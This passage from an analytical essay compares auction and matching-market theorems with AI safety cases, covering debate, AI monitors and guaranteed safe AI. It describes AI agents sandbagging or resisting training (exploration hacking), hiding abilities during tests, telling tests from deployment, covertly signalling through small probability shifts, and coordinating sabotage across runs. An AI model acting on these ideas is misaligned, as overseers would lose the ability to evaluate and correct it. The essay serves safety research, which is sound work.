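Even if the theorem is certain, the argument therefore has only about a 77% chance of working. If a premise fails, the theorem no longer gives a reason to think the system is safe. The system may still be safe, just as the residency match behaved almost as the simple theorems predict even though some applicants applied as couples.

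The 77% figure assumes that the premises fail independently, but this assumption matters less than one might expect because 77% is already close to the worst case. The probability that all the premises hold would be 75% if no two ever failed together and 95% if they always failed together.

The larger problem is that the calculation treats failures as accidents. Suppose that 95% means each premise holds in 95% of situations. For a participant who acts in one randomly chosen situation, all five premises will hold 77% of the time. But if she can look through ten independent situations and act in whichever has a defect, the probability that she finds none falls to about 8%. The penalty scheme above has the same weakness. If the average chance of detection is 50%, compliance seems clearly better than breaking the rule, but an agent that can recognise the occasions when the chance is below 10%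 will break the rule on those.

The 95% could instead be our confidence that a premise holds in every situation. In that case, searching for a defect cannot make a true premise false, but it can show that our confidence was too high, particularly if the evidence for the premise came from participants who had no reason to look for one.

Roth describes how Australia sold two satellite television licences by sealed bids. Under the rules, if the winner withdrew, the next-highest bid would win. A newcomer to the industry had submitted the highest bid, the next highest, and the one after that. By withdrawing its bids one at a time, it bought both licences for far less than its original winning bids. An estimate of how often bidders withdraw, based on ordinary companies, would have been useless here, because the newcomer had found the rule that made withdrawal profitable and built its whole strategy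 around it.

### What a proof covers and a test does not

A dominant-strategy proof covers every strategy in the model, including those that nobody has thought of. In a second-price auction with the assumed payoffs, a bidder cannot do better than bidding honestly, even if she has unlimited computing power and predicts her rivals perfectly. A designer who relies on such a proof does not have to guess how clever future participants will be.

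Testers can find a flaw, but their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, especially if other people will later search harder. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Even without an opponent, tests support weaker conclusions than they appear to. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing that test. Conditions may also change if, for example, human drivers become more aggressive around cars they know will give way.

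Like Roth, they compare their field with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

Tests of language models by Zhu and colleagues give the theorem some further support. The stronger models bid almost exactly their values under the standard instructions, and whenever GPT-5 wrote out a formal derivation before bidding, its error was zero. If this pattern continues, then as models improve, it will be safer to assume that participants find the best strategy, and test results from older models will become less relevant.

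But it may not improve evenly. Claude Sonnet 5 made mistakes even in a clock auction, where it should be obvious that honesty is the best strategy. When the instructions described bidders' values as related, it dropped out at a price about $2.12 away from its value on average, compared with $0.49 when they described the values as independent.

A theorem also makes a system easier to check, because reviewers can test specific assumptions, such as that no bidder can register twice, instead of trying to anticipate everything an agent might do. But this helps only with assumptions that somebody has written down. A test with real participants can expose an assumption that nobody noticed, as the Arizona auctions did when students began placing bids only to cancel them.

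### Stronger agents and the other premises

A more capable agent is more likely to find the best strategy within the theorem's model, but it is also better at finding profitable actions outside that model. The participants who most undermined the assumptions of spectrum auctions were well-advised companies. So evidence that stronger AI models play the modelled game correctly does not show that a system containing them will be safer.

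AI agents have already gone beyond the setting their designers intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that agents under evaluation at OpenAI had done so in July 2026.

The residency match suggests another way capability could matter. Roth advised applicants to be honest partly because few could gain by misreporting and partly because those few could not tell who they were. The match's designers could identify them, but only by rerunning the match with everyone's lists. An AI agent that could predict those lists well might be able to work out whether its user was one of the few who could gain. A company whose agent wrote lists for thousands of applicants would already have many of the lists.

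Such an agent might also have one client misreport to help another, because the theorem does not rule out lies that help another applicant without hurting the liar.

This extension to AI is an inference from the structure of the match, and nobody has reported an agent doing either. An agent's predictions might also be too inaccurate to be useful, since a lie helps only if a long chain of rejections leads back to the right person. Better prediction would probably weaken only one of the two reasons for Roth's advice. It would remove applicants' ignorance, but it would not increase the number who could gain by acting alone, which is small because lists are short.

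One way to make a safety argument depend less on its premises is to prove a theorem that assumes less. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) does not assume that the designer knows what an AI agent wants or can do. In one of its examples, a strong AI has to choose a number between 0 and 1 that should match some quantity in the world. Only the strong AI can observe this quantity, and its bias makes it prefer a number that is too high. A weaker AI monitors it and knows how biased it is, but has a bias of its own. People's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the right one.

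The table applies their formulas to a monitor whose preferred number is 0.1 too high. In the first row, the monitor can only let the strong AI choose freely or impose a fixed number.

| What the monitor controls | Average loss if the strong AI is unbiased | Average loss if the strong AI's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| The set of permitted numbers | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The strong AI's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

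Giving the monitor more control helps when the strong AI is badly biased. Otherwise it hurts, because the monitor uses that control to pursue its own preferences. People who don't know the biases cannot tell which arrangement is best.

Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward schemes, each right for one level of bias in the strong AI. The menu gives people exactly the right number if the monitor's bias is below a known limit. If the monitor picks the wrong scheme to serve its own ends, the strong AI will sometimes choose an extreme number such as 1.8, which the monitor dislikes even more than the right number. The monitor therefore picks the right scheme.

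This theorem allows for a dishonest monitor but assumes that the monitor reads the strong AI's bias perfectly. Suppose an honest monitor underestimates that bias by 0.05. The strong AI then jumps to 1.8 whenever the right number is above 0.95, and by the paper's formulas the average loss rises from zero to 0.036. The loss would be only 0.0225 if the same monitor made the same mistake while setting rewards freely, so the threat that keeps the monitor honest also increases the loss from honest mistakes.

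Bergemann and colleagues also derive a very strong result from strong premises. If several agents hold different beliefs about one another and the designer can offer rewards of any size, the designer can bring about any outcome. They present this as a benchmark and suggest looking for mechanisms that depend less on the details of agents' beliefs.

### A safety case built on debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question that may be too hard for a human judge to answer unaided. The judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying will lose because the opponent can point out the lie. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base a safety argument on debate. The paper describes itself as the first such sketch whose central evidence is theory about training rather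 than test results.

The imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. It might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. One copy advises researchers but cannot run code, while another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the second copy sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

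The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | What has to be true in practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Ordinary training can find those strategies in a realistic time | Weak, from much simpler games |
| | The model does not avoid trying strategies that it does not want training to reinforce | No reliable method yet |
| With those strategies, answers are mostly correct | Small errors in parts of an argument do not change its conclusion | None yet |
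| | Step-by-step argument favours true answers over false ones | Theoretical arguments, with known gaps |
| | Human judges make few systematic errors, and AI judges imitate them faithfully | Trials and evaluations proposed |
| The error rate stays low during use | The developers keep retraining the system often enough | Depends on the developers' procedures |
| The remaining errors cannot do serious harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, resets work, and separate runs do not coordinate | Threat modelling and calculation proposed |

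*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate in which one AI, the prover, breaks a question into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Under certain conditions, correct answers are an equilibrium of this game. This result mainly supports the second claim, and is meant to rule out obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time.

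One condition is that the prover can find a sound argument for the correct answer. Another is stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. In the equilibrium theorem, each may fail with probability at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1), where ε is a chosen error level, ρ measures how much each step magnifies errors, and *d* is the depth of the argument. If ε is 5%, ρ is 2 and *d* is 5, each condition may fail in fewer than one case in a thousand. Only empirical evidence can show whether real research questions meet this standard, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of stability blank.

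The theorem also cannot show that training reaches the equilibrium. A model might deliberately avoid a good counterargument during training so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), models trained to underperform in chosen areas resisted further training in those areas while performing normally on related tasks.

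The claim about harm raises the problem of selection again. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. The average run would contain only ten, but a system that chose its moment could put all 1,000 bad actions from 100 runs into a single run. The argument therefore needs the 1% limit to hold in every run. Buhl and colleagues assume that errors are as harmful as possible and stress that runs must be isolated from one another. They also warn that runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same model produces them all.

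Correct answers may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a related form of debate in which one AI reports a series of probabilities and another can challenge any of them. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so a debater can shift each probability slightly up or down to convey information about something the judge never asked about. Each shift is too small to change the verdict, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

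The theorem for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions similarly did not cover revenue. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a persistent bias. This would limit the strategy they studied but would give the judge more work.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques", though they are hopeful about improving it. Their sketch is useful partly because it shows which premises lack evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different objection, that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly answers this by including retraining during use, but most of its argument concerns a system already designed.

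### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger guarantees than an incentive argument usually provides. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

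For an AI that controls traffic lights, for example, the world model would describe how cars and pedestrians move, and the specification might forbid green lights in conflicting directions. The verifier would show that no input could make the system break that rule.

Sceptics can accept every such proof and still doubt the world model. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires that model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. None of the market designers managed this, although their markets had written rules and far fewer possible actions than the wider world. A model built early in the incentive auction's design would have included station owners bidding separately, but probably not private equity firms that bought stations because of the auction.

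Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is also difficult to write, because neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This reduces reliance on any single definition but does not help if all the specifications omit the same thing.

Their answer to incomplete models is to be pessimistic and, where possible, have the world model allow for more than can really happen. The second-price theorem already does this for rivals' bids, which it allows to be anything. But it makes an exact assumption about what the bidder wants, and several of its failures came from that assumption.

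A system that had to be safe against every conceivable effect could do almost nothing. The designer therefore still has to decide where to be pessimistic, and she cannot derive that decision from the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues can fairly reply that tests rest on a world model too. Anyone who relies on a test assumes that it resembles real use, usually without writing down in what respects. Critics can examine a written model, which is a good reason to prefer explicit ones, but the guarantee still applies only to the model. If a verifier shows that the probability of harm is below one in a million, it does so on the assumption that the world model is right. For most systems, the chance that the model is wrong will be far larger than one in a million.

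Several independent safeguards could make up for this. If two safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred, both fail one time in ten thousand. Buhl and colleagues hope to combine separate arguments in the same way. Two independent arguments that each fail 23% of the time would both fail about 5% of the time.

Independence matters much more here than it did for the five premises. If both arguments assume that the agent cannot recognise a test, both fail if it can. Different kinds of support, such as formal verification of the code, checks for collusion, and legal penalties for the companies involved, are less likely to share an assumption.

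### Pilots, revision and reversible failure

Market designers rarely relied on a theorem alone. They ran pilots, revised the rules after each sale, and could usually recover from a mistake. How well this approach works for AI depends on how much harm a failure would do and on whether agents behave the same way in tests as in deployment.

A pilot is informative only if participants behave in it much as they will later. Students in a laboratory auction knew they were in an experiment, but they had no reason to hide what they could do. An AI agent might have such a reason if performing well led to tighter restrictions.

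Bergemann and colleagues analyse this case. In their model, agents can hide abilities they have but cannot fake ones they lack. If more capable agents are also less biased, the designer can use test results to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to underperform. The designer then does as well as if she had known each agent's type. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them, so they pretend to be weak. Testing then doesn't help, and her best option is to give every agent the same permissions.

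An agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can also help the designer. Suppose the agent would gain 10 by misbehaving in real use but lose 40 by misbehaving in a test. It does better by behaving if it thinks the chance of a test is above 20%. Realistic tests can therefore discourage misbehaviour as well as detect it. But this is another incentive argument with its own premises, and it fails if the agent learns to tell tests from real use. Bergemann and colleagues leave a full treatment of the problem to future work. Their framework is static, so it does not cover a designer who changes the rules in response to what agents do.

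The FCC revised its auction rules after bidders exploited them. In its early auctions, according to Roth, bidders used the last three digits of six-digit bids to name particular licences and so threaten one another. In 1997 the FCC restricted bids to preset amounts, which left no spare digits to signal with. Revising the rules afterwards worked because the signals were visible in the published bids, the damage was limited to money, and there would be another auction. An AI developer can revise a system in the same way as long as its failures are also visible and limited.

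Buhl and colleagues try to create these conditions with the offline data centre, regular resets and continual retraining. They say the argument breaks down in high-stakes settings, where a few bad actions could be disastrous. Retraining after a mistake would then be too late, and the claim that remaining errors cannot do serious harm is false by definition. One of their ideas is to apply the same checks to proposed actions before the system carries out any of them.

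Replaying past cases, as the residency match's designers did with old lists, is another way to learn without putting anyone at risk. AI developers can replay recorded tasks to compare two sets of rules. But the old lists could not show whether applicants had already been gaming the match, and a record of an agent's past behaviour likewise does not show what it was holding back or how it would respond to new rules.

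Designers can also choose what happens when a premise fails. When the incentive auction's software ran out of time, the FCC might overpay for a station, but its owner still had no reason to bid dishonestly. In prover-estimator debate, a question that fails the stability condition gets no answer, so the system becomes less useful without becoming less honest. A developer can likewise aim for failures that waste money or reduce usefulness before they reduce safety. This doesn't require knowing how often the premise will fail, but it works only for failures that someone has anticipated.
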